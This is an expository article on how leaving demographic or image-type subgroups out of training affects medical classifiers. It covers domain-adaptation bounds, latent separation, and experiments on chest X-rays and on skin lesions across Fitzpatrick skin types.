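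With unlimited data, the average of the single-number TVs cannot exceed the joint TV, but it can be much smaller, so doubling the average does not give a guaranteed limit on the change in accuracy. This limitation applies to the values that Alloula and colleagues report, most of which lie between 0 and 0.25 outside the skin dataset. These values are useful for comparing attributes, but the actual change in accuracy could exceed them without contradicting the theorem.

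The team also used two other distances. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If all the men have the value 0 and all the women have 0.01, their TV is 1 but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. The team again calculated it one number at a time and averaged the results, so it would also be zero in the example with four combinations.

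The Fréchet distance treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the centres and spreads of the two clouds. For a single number with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

The full version also accounts for how the numbers vary together, so it would detect the difference in the four-combination example. It would miss differences in shape between clouds with the same centre and spread. Neither distance can replace TV in the theorem, but all three ranked the subgroups similarly, so the ranking is less likely to be an artifact of the histogram method.

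### A distance that fits the classifier

The theorem doesn't need the full TV. Step 2 of the proof uses only the regions in which a last layer makes a particular diagnosis. For a standard last layer, such a region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The proof still works if $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between men and women in the probability that a representation falls in such a region, which is never larger than the TV and may be much smaller.

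Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced this distance measure to the study of transfer between datasets in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They point out that a finite sample is not enough to reliably compute the full TV between arbitrary distributions of real-valued data. The restricted distance is easier to approximate, by training a linear classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the best possible probe is correct with probability $a$ on equal numbers from each group, the distance is $2a - 1$ on the scale used for TV. An accuracy of 50% means a distance of 0, 60% means 0.2 and 100% means 1.

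Finding the best linear probe is computationally hard, so researchers train a probe in the usual way and accept that a better one may exist. The result is again an estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit. But unlike the average of separate histograms, a probe can combine evidence from all the numbers in the representation.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used a related distance to limit the error on an unseen group. For the hospital, and leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

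$$\text{error}_{\text{women}} \le \text{error}_{\text{men}} + D + \lambda$$

Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree on a different fraction of men than of women, and $D$ is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error on men plus the error on women for the single classifier that makes this sum smallest. If the error on men is 10%, $D$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the error on women is at most 19%.

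The proof compares the hospital's model with that best shared classifier. The model's error on women is at most the shared classifier's error on women plus the rate at which the two disagree on women. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their disagreement rate on men. They can disagree about a man only if at least one of them is wrong, so the rate on men is at most the sum of their errors on men.

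The hospital could estimate $D$ without knowing any woman's diagnosis, but it would need labels for both sexes to estimate the same-label distance in Alloula and colleagues' theorem. However, $\lambda$ also depends on the women's diagnoses, so a hospital without those diagnoses has to assume that some classifier works well for both groups.

An experiment from 2006 illustrates why a small distance is not enough. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original representation, which had three million yes-or-no features, with two compressed versions of 200 numbers each. One version used random combinations of the features. The other used a method that represents words through their association with features common in both kinds of text.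 The probe accuracies below follow from the distances they report:

| Representation | Probe accuracy, news or biomedical | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 95% | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 56% | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Shared associations | 55% | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The two compressed versions made the kinds of text about equally hard to tell apart, but the random one had lost much of the information needed for the task. The original features made the kinds of text easy to tell apart, which means the distance between them was large, yet transfer was still fairly good, with an error only about four points higher than with the best representation. The three rows don't isolate the effect of distance because the representations also differ in other ways.

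### When groups match but labels don't

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which two groups have identical distributions of representations, but a classifier that is perfect on one group is wrong about every member of the other. In a medical version, suppose a measurement is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in men and between 1 and 2 in women. Men have fluid if their value is above −0.5, and women have it if theirs is below 1.5. The single rule "fluid if the value is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly.

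Now a model adds 1 to every man's value and subtracts 1 from every woman's. Both groups are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody could tell them apart without the diagnoses. But the men with fluid are in the upper half and the women with fluid in the lower half. Any rule that is right about a man with a given value is wrong about a woman with the same value, so the error rates for men and women always add up to 100%.

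This agrees with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1. It is also consistent with the theorem of Alloula and colleagues. The overall TV between men and women is 0, but it is 1 among patients with fluid, so the mismatch appears only when we compare examples with the same label.

Something similar probably happened in the worst runs with purple digits, where the training method seems to have matched purple 4s with green 2s.

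Matching the overall distributions also forces errors when the groups have different rates of disease. In the chest X-ray archive, about 20% of women's images and 25% of men's show fluid. If men and women had the same overall distribution of representations, any last layer would diagnose fluid equally often in both. It could not match both true rates, so its error rates for the two sexes would add up to at least five percentage points.

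Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit that also covers partial matching:

$$\text{error}_{\text{men}} + \text{error}_{\text{women}} \ge \frac{1}{2}(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

Here $d_Y$ is the distance between the groups' label distributions, and $d_Z$ is the distance between their representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which also run from 0 to 1. The limit applies when $d_Y$ is at least as large as $d_Z$, but it can be weak. For the rates of 20% and 25%, it gives a minimum combined error of only about 0.1 points, far below the five points from the simple count.

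They also trained networks to form similar representations of two collections of handwritten or printed digits, with labels for only one of the two. In all four tests, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose during the first few rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled one kept rising. The collections contain the digits in different proportions, so the decline fits the theory. The experiment doesn't rule out that the networks were also matching the wrong digits with each other.

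A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), extends the setting to more than two classes and matches the distributions of representations within each label instead of overall. Men and women with fluid can then have the same distribution, and so can men and women without it. Because fluid is more common in men, the overall distributions still differ, so a classifier can diagnose fluid at the correct rate in each group.

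### A group can be readable without affecting the prediction

A probe measures decodability, which is how well a simple classifier can predict the subgroup from the representation. High decodability among examples with the same label rules out invariance, but it doesn't show that the last layer uses the subgroup information. In the example with $u$ and $v$, a probe can identify every patient's sex from $v$, but a last layer with $w_2 = 0$ doesn't use $v$.

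Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, trained a network to detect deepfakes (faces that AI has generated or altered). Their method, IIL, sorts six groups defined by gender and skin tone into partitions, chosen so that the detector's losses differ most between them. It then penalises the detector if rescaling its output would improve its predictions for some partitions. It also samples the groups equally and penalises differences between them in average scores and false alarms.

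The team then trained probes to identify the demographic group from the detectors' representations of 4,713 images. A probe that always guessed the most common group would be right 17.0% of the time. The table compares IIL with EfficientNet-B4, which is a standard image network, and two earlier detectors designed for fairness. The last column gives the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of fakes caught or the share of real faces wrongly flagged.

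| Detector | Probe accuracy, six groups | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 55.1% | 17.6 points |
| DAG-FDD | 37.7% | 12.2 points |
| PG-FDD | 22.1% | 9.6 points |
| IIL | 41.1% | 1.5 points |

IIL had by far the smallest gap, although the group was easier to decode from its representations than from those of either earlier fairness method. Ezeakunne and colleagues write in their main text that the groups are harder to decode from IIL than from DAG-FDD, but their figures show the opposite for the six groups. They explain the small gap by saying that IIL changes how the classifier uses information about the group without removing it.

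PG-FDD shows that a detector's error rates can differ substantially between groups even when a probe can barely identify the group from its representations. The probe was only five points better than guessing, yet the detector's error rates differed by almost ten points between two of the groups. If a detector wrongly flags one group's real faces ten percentage points more often than another's, its flags can be used to predict group, with a flag meaning the first group and no flag meaning the second. On equal numbers of real faces from the two groups, those predictions would be right only 55% of the time. A probe result close to chance is therefore weak evidence against a ten-point gap.

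The probes in this study compared real and fake faces together, so some of their accuracy could come from differences in how many fakes each group contained. All six groups were in the training data, so the study doesn't test transfer to an unseen group.

Performance on an unseen group can depend on whether the representation lacks information about group membership or the last layer just ignores it. If men and women with the same diagnosis have the same representations, no new last layer can perform differently on them. If the representation encodes sex but the current last layer ignores it, that protection lasts only until someone retrains the layer. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned the layer on data in which all the women were healthy could make the model's diagnoses depend on sex.

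## Chest X-rays: patient groups and types of image

A neural network can easily tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but fluid around the lungs looks much the same in men and women. Sex is therefore visible in the X-rays but largely irrelevant to the task, and the digits had no attribute like that. Alloula and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of X-rays from a Boston hospital, and divided it in ten ways. Six divisions concern the patient, such as sex or age. The other four concern the image: its angle, whether the patient was lying down, whether the machine was portable, and whether tubes or other support devices are in view.

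The team followed the same steps as for the digits, with 22,353 X-rays in each fine-tuning set and 26,590 for testing. The task was to detect fluid. These are the slopes for full fine-tuning, averaged over the two groups in each division:

| Attribute | Groups | Difference in fluid rates | Slope of balanced accuracy | Slope of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Side, front | 10 points | 0.034 | 0.012 |
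| Procedure | Portable, fixed machine | 24 points | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Orientation | Lying down, upright | 15 points | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Support devices | Absent, present | 22 points | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Age | Under 60, over 60 | 12 points | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Sex | Women, men | 5 points | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Insurance | Private, other | 5 points | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Language | English, other | 0 points | 0.001 | 0.001 |
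| Marital status | Married, unmarried | 5 points | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Race | White, non-White | 8 points | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Random split | | 1 point | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Leaving a view out of fine-tuning therefore lowers balanced accuracy on that view by about 3.4 points. Leaving out one sex lowers accuracy on that sex by 0.4 points, and leaving out a racial group does not lower accuracy on that group.

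### Why the view matters more than the patient's sex

In an upright patient seen from the front, fluid usually blunts the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. From the side, the earliest sign is at the back of the chest. If the patient is lying down, the fluid may spread out behind the lung and appear only as a haze. Fine-tuning on frontal images alone does not train a model to detect the signs in side views. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the need for different features in each view also explains why the two views stay far apart in the representation, whatever the mix of images in fine-tuning, but they did not test this directly.

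A woman's X-ray may show breast tissue and a smaller chest, but fluid collects in the same places and looks similar, so what a model learns from men should mostly carry over. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, under-representation need not harm a group if the relationship between image and diagnosis is similar across groups, but training often favours the majority even when the model could fit everyone.

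Part of the loss on an absent view probably comes from the model's decision threshold, the score above which it diagnoses fluid. Balanced accuracy depends on this threshold, while AUC depends only on how well the model ranks patients. If the scores follow bell curves, worse ranking should lower both measures by similar amounts for a model of about this accuracy. But for view, the slope of balanced accuracy is nearly three times the slope of AUC. A model fine-tuned without side views may therefore still rank them fairly well, but score them too high or too low overall. A hospital could correct that with a separate threshold for side views, which would take far fewer labelled images than retraining. For procedure, the two slopes are closer, so more of the loss comes from worse ranking.

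### Rival explanations

The digit experiment ruled out three common explanations for why some groups need their own data: rarity in pretraining, low accuracy before fine-tuning and an uneven mix of labels. Alloula and colleagues also tested these explanations on real data. They retrained only the last layer and measured the slope of each group's loss (a measure of error) as its allocation rose, then compared that slope with each of the three properties. A negative slope means that the group benefits from its own data.

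They did this for the X-rays and for two other datasets, HAM10000 (images of skin lesions) and Civil Comments (online comments labelled for toxicity). The table gives the correlations, with an asterisk where they are statistically significant:

| Property of the group | MIMIC-CXR (22 groups) | HAM10000 (10 groups) | Civil Comments (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pretraining data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
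| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.52* | 0.06 | 0.93* |
| Label imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95* |

The team concludes that none of the three explanations works consistently, and the near-zero correlations for skin lesions support that. Rarity is the weakest of the three. For example, patients with support devices make up less than a quarter of the X-ray archive, yet the model's loss on them did not fall as their allocation rose.

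Initial accuracy is a better predictor of how much a group gains from its own data than the conclusion suggests. For both the X-rays and the comments, the correlations were positive, meaning that groups on which the model was less accurate gained more, as the usual advice assumes. The skin result is weak evidence against this, since with ten groups a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant. A few groups may be responsible for the very high correlations in Civil Comments. Comments that mention race or sexual orientation are toxic more than twice as often as comments that don't, and these two attributes also had by far the steepest slopes.

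Latent separation is the only measure compared that correlates significantly with sensitivity in all three datasets. However, its correlations in full fine-tuning and training from scratch range from 0.33 to 0.93, and the weakest is below the correlation of 0.52 for initial accuracy on X-rays. Alloula and colleagues also don't report whether separation still predicts sensitivity among real groups with the same initial accuracy. The best evidence on that point is still the digit results, where the initial accuracies were equal.

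The difference in fluid rates between the two groups may also help explain the slopes for X-rays. Its correlation with the slopes in the first table is about 0.57 for balanced accuracy and 0.70 for AUC. One reason may be that hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. These patients more often have fluid around the lungs and tubes in place, so leaving out portable X-rays also leaves out many of the sickest patients. But fluid rates can't fully explain the slopes. View has the steepest slope for balanced accuracy but only a ten-point difference in fluid rates, while support devices have a 22-point difference and a modest slope.

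Because the attributes overlap, the ten divisions of this one archive also provide fewer than ten independent tests. The four divisions based on image attributes have the four steepest slopes. A correlation across all ten may therefore mostly reflect whether an attribute describes the image or the patient, and these two kinds of attribute differ in many ways besides latent separation.

### Two foundation models

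A hospital today would probably start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained for many uses. Alloula and colleagues tried two for radiology, each pretrained on more than a million images. CheXagent was pretrained on images paired with text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 on images alone. The team used each model to compute representations of 16,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and trained a new last layer to detect fluid, again varying the allocation. They also fine-tuned CheXagent with LoRA.

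In both models, the image attributes separated the X-rays most, followed by age, race and sex. The team therefore predicted, correctly, that a hospital should balance its data by type of image first. Compared with leaving a group out, balancing by view or procedure raised average accuracy on the groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. The correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 for last-layer training and was 0.78 for LoRA. With about ten attributes, a correlation of 0.60 is borderline significant.

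Similar representations of men and women can't explain the small effect of sex in these models. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied RAD-DINO, a close relative of the second model, on the same archive. A linear probe on its representations identified sex with an AUC of 0.997, and each type of view with an AUC of at least 0.998. An AUC of 0.997 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.92 between the representations of men and women. The rates of fluid in men and women are too similar to account for much of that distance, so the theorem on similar representations guarantees almost nothing here.

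A better explanation is that sex and fluid affect different directions in the representation, like $v$ and $u$ in the example where a last layer trained on men diagnosed every woman correctly. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, and then found the directions in which its representations varied most. The first direction mainly separated men from women, and the second mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones. Glocker and colleagues caution that their plots could miss weaker links between sex and disease.

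Alloula and colleagues' average distance may still rank view above sex for a good reason. Changing the view probably alters many of the numbers in the representation, including those that encode signs of fluid, whereas sex may alter fewer. If so, the ranking is useful for planning data collection, even though it does not measure the distance in the theorem. A probe would be much less useful because it predicts sex and view almost equally well.

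Gupta and colleagues also found that how easily demographics could be read from a model's layers poorly predicted performance gaps between groups that were all in the training data. Race was hardest to read from RAD-DINO's early layers, yet classifiers built on those layers had some of the largest gaps. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) likewise found that how strongly chest X-ray models encode demographics is separable from how fairly they diagnose.

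The pretraining data for foundation models usually includes every demographic group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, set aside 44,636 MIMIC-CXR images for testing and then found 40,828 of them in the list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO. That model had therefore been trained on unlabelled X-rays of both sexes from the same hospital. If it performed only slightly worse on women after being fine-tuned on men, that would be little evidence of how a model never trained on women's X-rays would perform.

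### Training on one sex

The flat line for sex seems to conflict with the results of Larrazabal and colleagues, whose models consistently did worse on the sex missing from training. They used two other archives, NIH ChestX-ray14 (48,568 images in each split) and CheXpert (27,147), and found the same pattern with three network designs. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on it was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

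Weng and colleagues returned to the same two archives because they suspected that the way researchers sampled the images affected the results. A single patient could have up to 89 X-rays in CheXpert or 184 in the NIH archive, so a few people could strongly influence a model. The team took one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible, and trained a separate model for each disease, repeating this for ten random splits. The share of women in the training data strongly affected the results for some diseases.

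Weng and colleagues also tested a physiological explanation for the gaps between men and women. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, which might make disease harder to detect in women. When they cropped the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts, performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained models on one archive to detect collapsed lungs and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only when the test images came from the NIH archive, whichever archive the models were trained on. This suggests the gaps came from something about the NIH images or labels, since a biological cause should have produced a gap in both archives.

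Cropping is a limited test because it also removes the lower part of the lungs and leaves other differences, such as the width of the chest. It also tested what causes the gap between the sexes. Breast tissue could still make it harder for a model trained only on men to diagnose women, even if a model trained on women performs well despite it.

The labels are another possible cause. Performance improved considerably when Weng and colleagues preferentially selected images that showed disease, which suggests that many images labelled healthy are not. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, found something similar for race in MIMIC-CXR. When they used a language model to extract more accurate labels for the same X-rays from the radiologists' reports, the difference in false-positive rates between Black and White patients shrank by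 18 to 24% in three models.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies may agree on the direction of the effect and differ mainly on its size. Alloula and colleagues found that leaving out one sex lowered AUC by only about 0.002, with little variation between runs. Larrazabal and colleagues tested their drop for statistical significance over 20 splits of the same archive. Such a test measures how repeatable a loss is, so even a very small loss can pass it.

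Pretraining is probably the most important difference, because only Alloula and colleagues' network had learned from X-rays of both sexes before fine-tuning. When they skipped this pretraining and trained on each allocation from the start, the slopes of loss were about ten times as steep as in last-layer fine-tuning.

The choice of disease could matter too. Weng and colleagues found that the effect of training on one sex depends on the disease, and Larrazabal and colleagues averaged over 14 diseases. Fluid around the lungs may be an unusually favourable case, since it was the easiest to detect of the eight labels that Gupta and colleagues tested.

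Training set size is a less likely explanation. Alloula and colleagues found slightly steeper slopes with smaller fine-tuning sets, but Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear loss with sets larger than Alloula's. A direct test would fine-tune the same network, first trained on photographs, on each of the three archives, leaving out one sex for each disease in turn.

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) supports Larrazabal and colleagues' findings with another kind of medical image. Models trained only on men did substantially better on men than on women. An ordinary model trained only on women did better on women, but by a smaller margin. These gaps may partly reflect differences in how hard men's and women's images are to classify.

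### What broad groups can hide

The slope for race compares White patients with all other patients. Alloula and colleagues warn that a flat line for such broad groups doesn't mean that race is irrelevant. In the sample of MIMIC-CXR that Glocker and colleagues used, fluid appeared in 27% of scans of White patients, 27% of scans of Asian patients and 16% of scans of Black patients. Combining Asian and Black patients into one non-White group averages over that difference. In CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues also found that their models were worse at detecting fluid in Black patients, even after matching the test groups for age and disease rates.

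Balanced accuracy can also hide a change. If leaving non-White patients out of fine-tuning raised the scores a model gives them, the model might detect fluid in five percentage points more of those who have it, but also wrongly flag five points more of those who don't. Balanced accuracy would stay the same, although more patients without fluid would go for unnecessary tests.

Lotfinia and colleagues found differences of this kind among models trained on all races. They built 117 classifiers, one for each combination of nine pretrained models and 13 findings, and tested them at two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. But at the hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR images, false-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the classifiers. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest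 rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, the rates differed significantly for 54 classifiers, and the median difference was six.

The pattern also appeared in models that the team had pretrained on racially balanced data. The study can't show what happens when a race is missing altogether. It also doesn't establish that AUC was equal, because a difference at the first hospital typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. All the AUC slopes in Alloula and colleagues' experiment are much smaller than that.

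### From adults to children

Age shows more clearly how much the choice of groups matters. Alloula and colleagues divided patients at age 60 and found a slope of 0.009. Almost all the patients in both groups were adults, since children account for less than 1% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*.

Developers often train medical models on adults only. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied such models to children, and all but two reported a loss of performance. In a 2024 study by Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, for example, a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.95 on adults and 0.82 on children. Differences between the datasets other than age may explain some of that gap.

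Studies that also adapted a model to children give a better idea of the cost of absence. Candemir (2015) used a program that finds the outline of the lungs by matching an X-ray to examples. The scores below measure how well its outlines overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100%:

| Age | Program designed for adults | Program adapted to children |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 36.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 to 11 | 83.2% | 92.5% |
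| 11 to 18 | 93.8% | 94.5% |

The loss was almost 50 points for infants and less than one point for teenagers, whose lungs have nearly the same shape as adults'. Rajaraman (2023) found a similar pattern with neural networks. For children under two, a network trained on children scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 for networks trained with adult data. In the two older groups, training on adults worked about as well as training on children. As in the contrast between view and sex, transfer fails where the anatomy relevant to the task looks different. The review does not report how far apart children and adults were in the models' representations, so these results do not test the latent separation hypothesis directly.

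Changing the threshold may not be enough for the youngest patients. Shin (2024) tested commercial software for adults on children's chest X-rays and found an AUC of at least 0.973 for each of four findings. At the standard threshold of 15%, however, the software detected only half the collapsed lungs in children aged about two or under. Lowering the threshold to 11% raised that to 60%.

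## Skin disease on skin tones missing from training

Models trained on adults did worst on infants, whose lungs look different in ways that matter for the task. Skin tone could cause similar problems, because it changes how some diseases look. Inflammation that turns light skin red, for instance, can be hard to see in a photograph of dark skin. Most collections of skin images include few images of dark-skinned patients, and some probably include none.

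### Measuring skin tone

Most studies group patients by Fitzpatrick type, a scale of how skin reacts to sunlight that runs from type I, very light skin that burns easily, to type VI, very dark skin that rarely burns. The scale is a poor measure of skin tone. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the original version had no types for dark skin. Critics say the current version still divides light skin more finely than dark. A person's type also stays the same when a tan darkens their skin.

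Judging skin type from a photograph adds further error. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, introduced Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases. They hired annotators to label the skin types and checked the labels against a dermatologist's on 312 images. Depending on the type, the annotators matched the dermatologist exactly 25 to 59% of the time and came within one type 71 to 85% of the time. Comparisons between the two ends of the scale are therefore more trustworthy than those between neighbouring types.

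Other researchers calculate skin tone from the colours in the image, using the individual typology angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L - 50}{b}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L$ is the skin's lightness and $b$ is how yellow it is. Skin with $L = 70$ and $b = 15$ has an angle of 53°, which is type II under one common set of thresholds. If dimmer light lowers $L$ to 60, the angle falls to 34° and the same skin is classified as type III.

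*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of calculating this angle on the 10,015 images of HAM10000, the archive of skin lesions that Alloula and colleagues also used. One method made a model seem less accurate as skin got darker, while another made the same predictions seem least accurate on the lightest skin. Two of the methods agreed on only eight images of type IV or darker skin, and a dermatologist thought that even those were probably dark photographs of skin that was type III or lighter.

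### Training on one end of the scale

Groh and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its final layers, which hold less than 1% of its weights. They fine-tuned it on two neighbouring skin types at a time and tested it on the other four. The last row of the table shows a model fine-tuned on a random selection of images from all six types.

| Fine-tuning images | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
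|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,755 of types I–II | | | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| 6,089 of types III–IV | 10.0% | 13.0% | | | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| 2,168 of types V–VI | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | | |
| 12,751 of all types | 15.8% | 16.9% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 15.5% |

These accuracies are low because the model had to choose among 114 conditions, where random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy mostly fell as the skin type got further from those in the fine-tuning set. The most informative results are for type V, where fine-tuning on types III and IV gave twice the accuracy of fine-tuning on types I and II. It did so with fewer images, so training set size can't explain the difference.

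The mix of diseases might explain the pattern. Of the 114 conditions, 25 have no images of type VI skin, and a condition common on types III to V but rare on types I and II would produce the same pattern. The bottom row doesn't show whether it does, because that model was also trained on more images.

Image source also affects accuracy across skin types. When Groh and colleagues trained on one atlas and tested on the other, accuracy was 40.1% on type I and 25.7% on type VI. When they swapped the atlases, accuracy was 6.6% on type I and 14.9% on type VI. So large differences between skin types, in either direction, can arise without anyone deliberately leaving a type out.

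Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, used seven conditions from the same collection. They fine-tuned a network on photographs of skin types I and II and measured its accuracy on three of the conditions. They then added eight photographs of one condition on type V or VI skin and trained it again.

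| Condition | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | Types V–VI, with eight added photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | 31.1% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| Psoriasis | 49.5% | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 49.2% | 54.5% | 61.8% |

For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, accuracy was lower on the darkest skin, but there were only 37 test images and the 95% interval was 10 to 38%. For psoriasis, accuracy was higher on the darkest skin, by too much to be chance. An appendix gives results for all seven conditions, from what seems to be a separate run. Accuracy was lower on skin types V and VI than on III and IV for four conditions and higher for three. It averaged 51% on types V and VI and 53% on III and IV.

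The model may have scored high on psoriasis because it overused that label on dark skin. Accuracy here means the share of psoriasis photographs that the model labels as psoriasis, so overusing the label would raise accuracy on psoriasis and lower it on other conditions. The choice of conditions may also make transfer to unseen skin types look better than it is. Sagers and colleagues chose the seven conditions partly because an earlier model had correctly identified at least some cases on skin types missing from its training.

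The large gains from eight photographs need similar caution. All eight showed the same disease, so dark skin appeared in the training set with only one diagnosis and could become a clue to it, like purple in the digit experiments. Results with computer-generated images suggest the same problem. When the team added 32 generated images of neutrophilic dermatoses on dark skin, accuracy for squamous cell carcinoma on dark skin fell from 56% to 43%. In a model trained on dark skin, adding generated images of squamous cell carcinoma on light skin cut accuracy for basal cell carcinoma on light skin from 66% to 31%. A clinic filling this kind of gap in its data should therefore add images of dark-skinned patients with every diagnosis the model has to distinguish.

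### Training sets of equal size

Shah and colleagues provide the comparison that these experiments lack. They combined Fitzpatrick17k with a smaller collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), and trained networks to tell malignant growths from benign ones. Every training set had 165 images, about half of them malignant. The table gives the average AUC over 20 runs:

| Training images | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
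|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A network trained only on the lightest skin did about as well on the darkest skin (types V and VI) as on the lightest, so an audit comparing the two groups would have found no gap. But a network trained only on types V and VI scored 0.05 higher on them, so leaving them out of training did reduce performance. A network trained on a balanced set, with only about 55 images of types V and VI, did just as well on those types as the network trained on them alone.

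The drop in performance was larger for the lightest skin, at 0.08 after training on types V and VI. Light skin is therefore not simply easier for models, and leaving a skin tone out of training can reduce performance at either end of the scale.

The 20 runs are not fully independent. Each used 215 of the team's 216 images of skin types V and VI, 165 for training and 50 for testing, so a few unusual images could affect all the results. Image source may also be a confounder, because DDI supplied 38% of the available images of types V and VI but only 12% of those of types I and II. A network trained on the lightest skin therefore probably had less exposure to DDI photographs as well as to dark skin.

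### Training a network to ignore skin type

Removing skin tone from a model's representation might help it transfer to new tones, if the representation separates patients by tone. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) tried this in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, using the tumour images in Fitzpatrick17k. A network trained on types I and II had an AUC of 0.872 on types III and IV and 0.835 on types V and VI. The test set had only about 400 images of types V and VI, so the 0.835 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. They didn't train a model on the missing types for comparison.

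Their method resembles the remedy for purple digits. A second classifier learns to predict skin type from the main network's representation of the image, while the main network learns to diagnose the image and keep the second classifier's prediction uncertain. The best version also reverses the training signal that passes from the second classifier to the main network, so that the signal makes skin type harder to identify instead of easier.

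This raised the AUC to 0.883 on types III and IV and 0.853 on types V and VI. A related method had almost no effect, with AUCs of 0.873 and 0.834. The study reports no repeated runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. It is also unclear why the method would help with dark skin in particular. The training images were all of types I and II, so the second classifier could learn only to tell those two apart, and the network was not directly trained to ignore the difference between light and dark skin.

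Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei then tried the approach on a larger archive, but had to calculate the skin types from the images. One version raised the AUC on photographs of mostly South Korean patients from 0.768 to 0.809, but the version that had worked best on Fitzpatrick17k lowered it to 0.740. The calculated types were unreliable. When Kalb and colleagues applied the same formula to HAM10000, it gave about a fifth of the images a darker type than a corrected version did. The network may therefore have learned to ignore lighting and camera colour more than skin tone, which could still help on photographs from another clinic.

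### Tone, disease or camera

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues created DDI to compare skin types more fairly (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, 2022). A biopsy confirmed the diagnosis in all 656 images. The team matched patients with skin types V and VI to patients with types I and II as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and photograph date.

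They tested existing models, including two trained mostly on white patients, and then fine-tuned those two on DDI. The table gives AUCs:

| Model | I–II before | V–VI before | I–II after | V–VI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. Fine-tuning closed the gap between light and dark skin in both models, so the photographs of dark skin were not inherently harder to classify.

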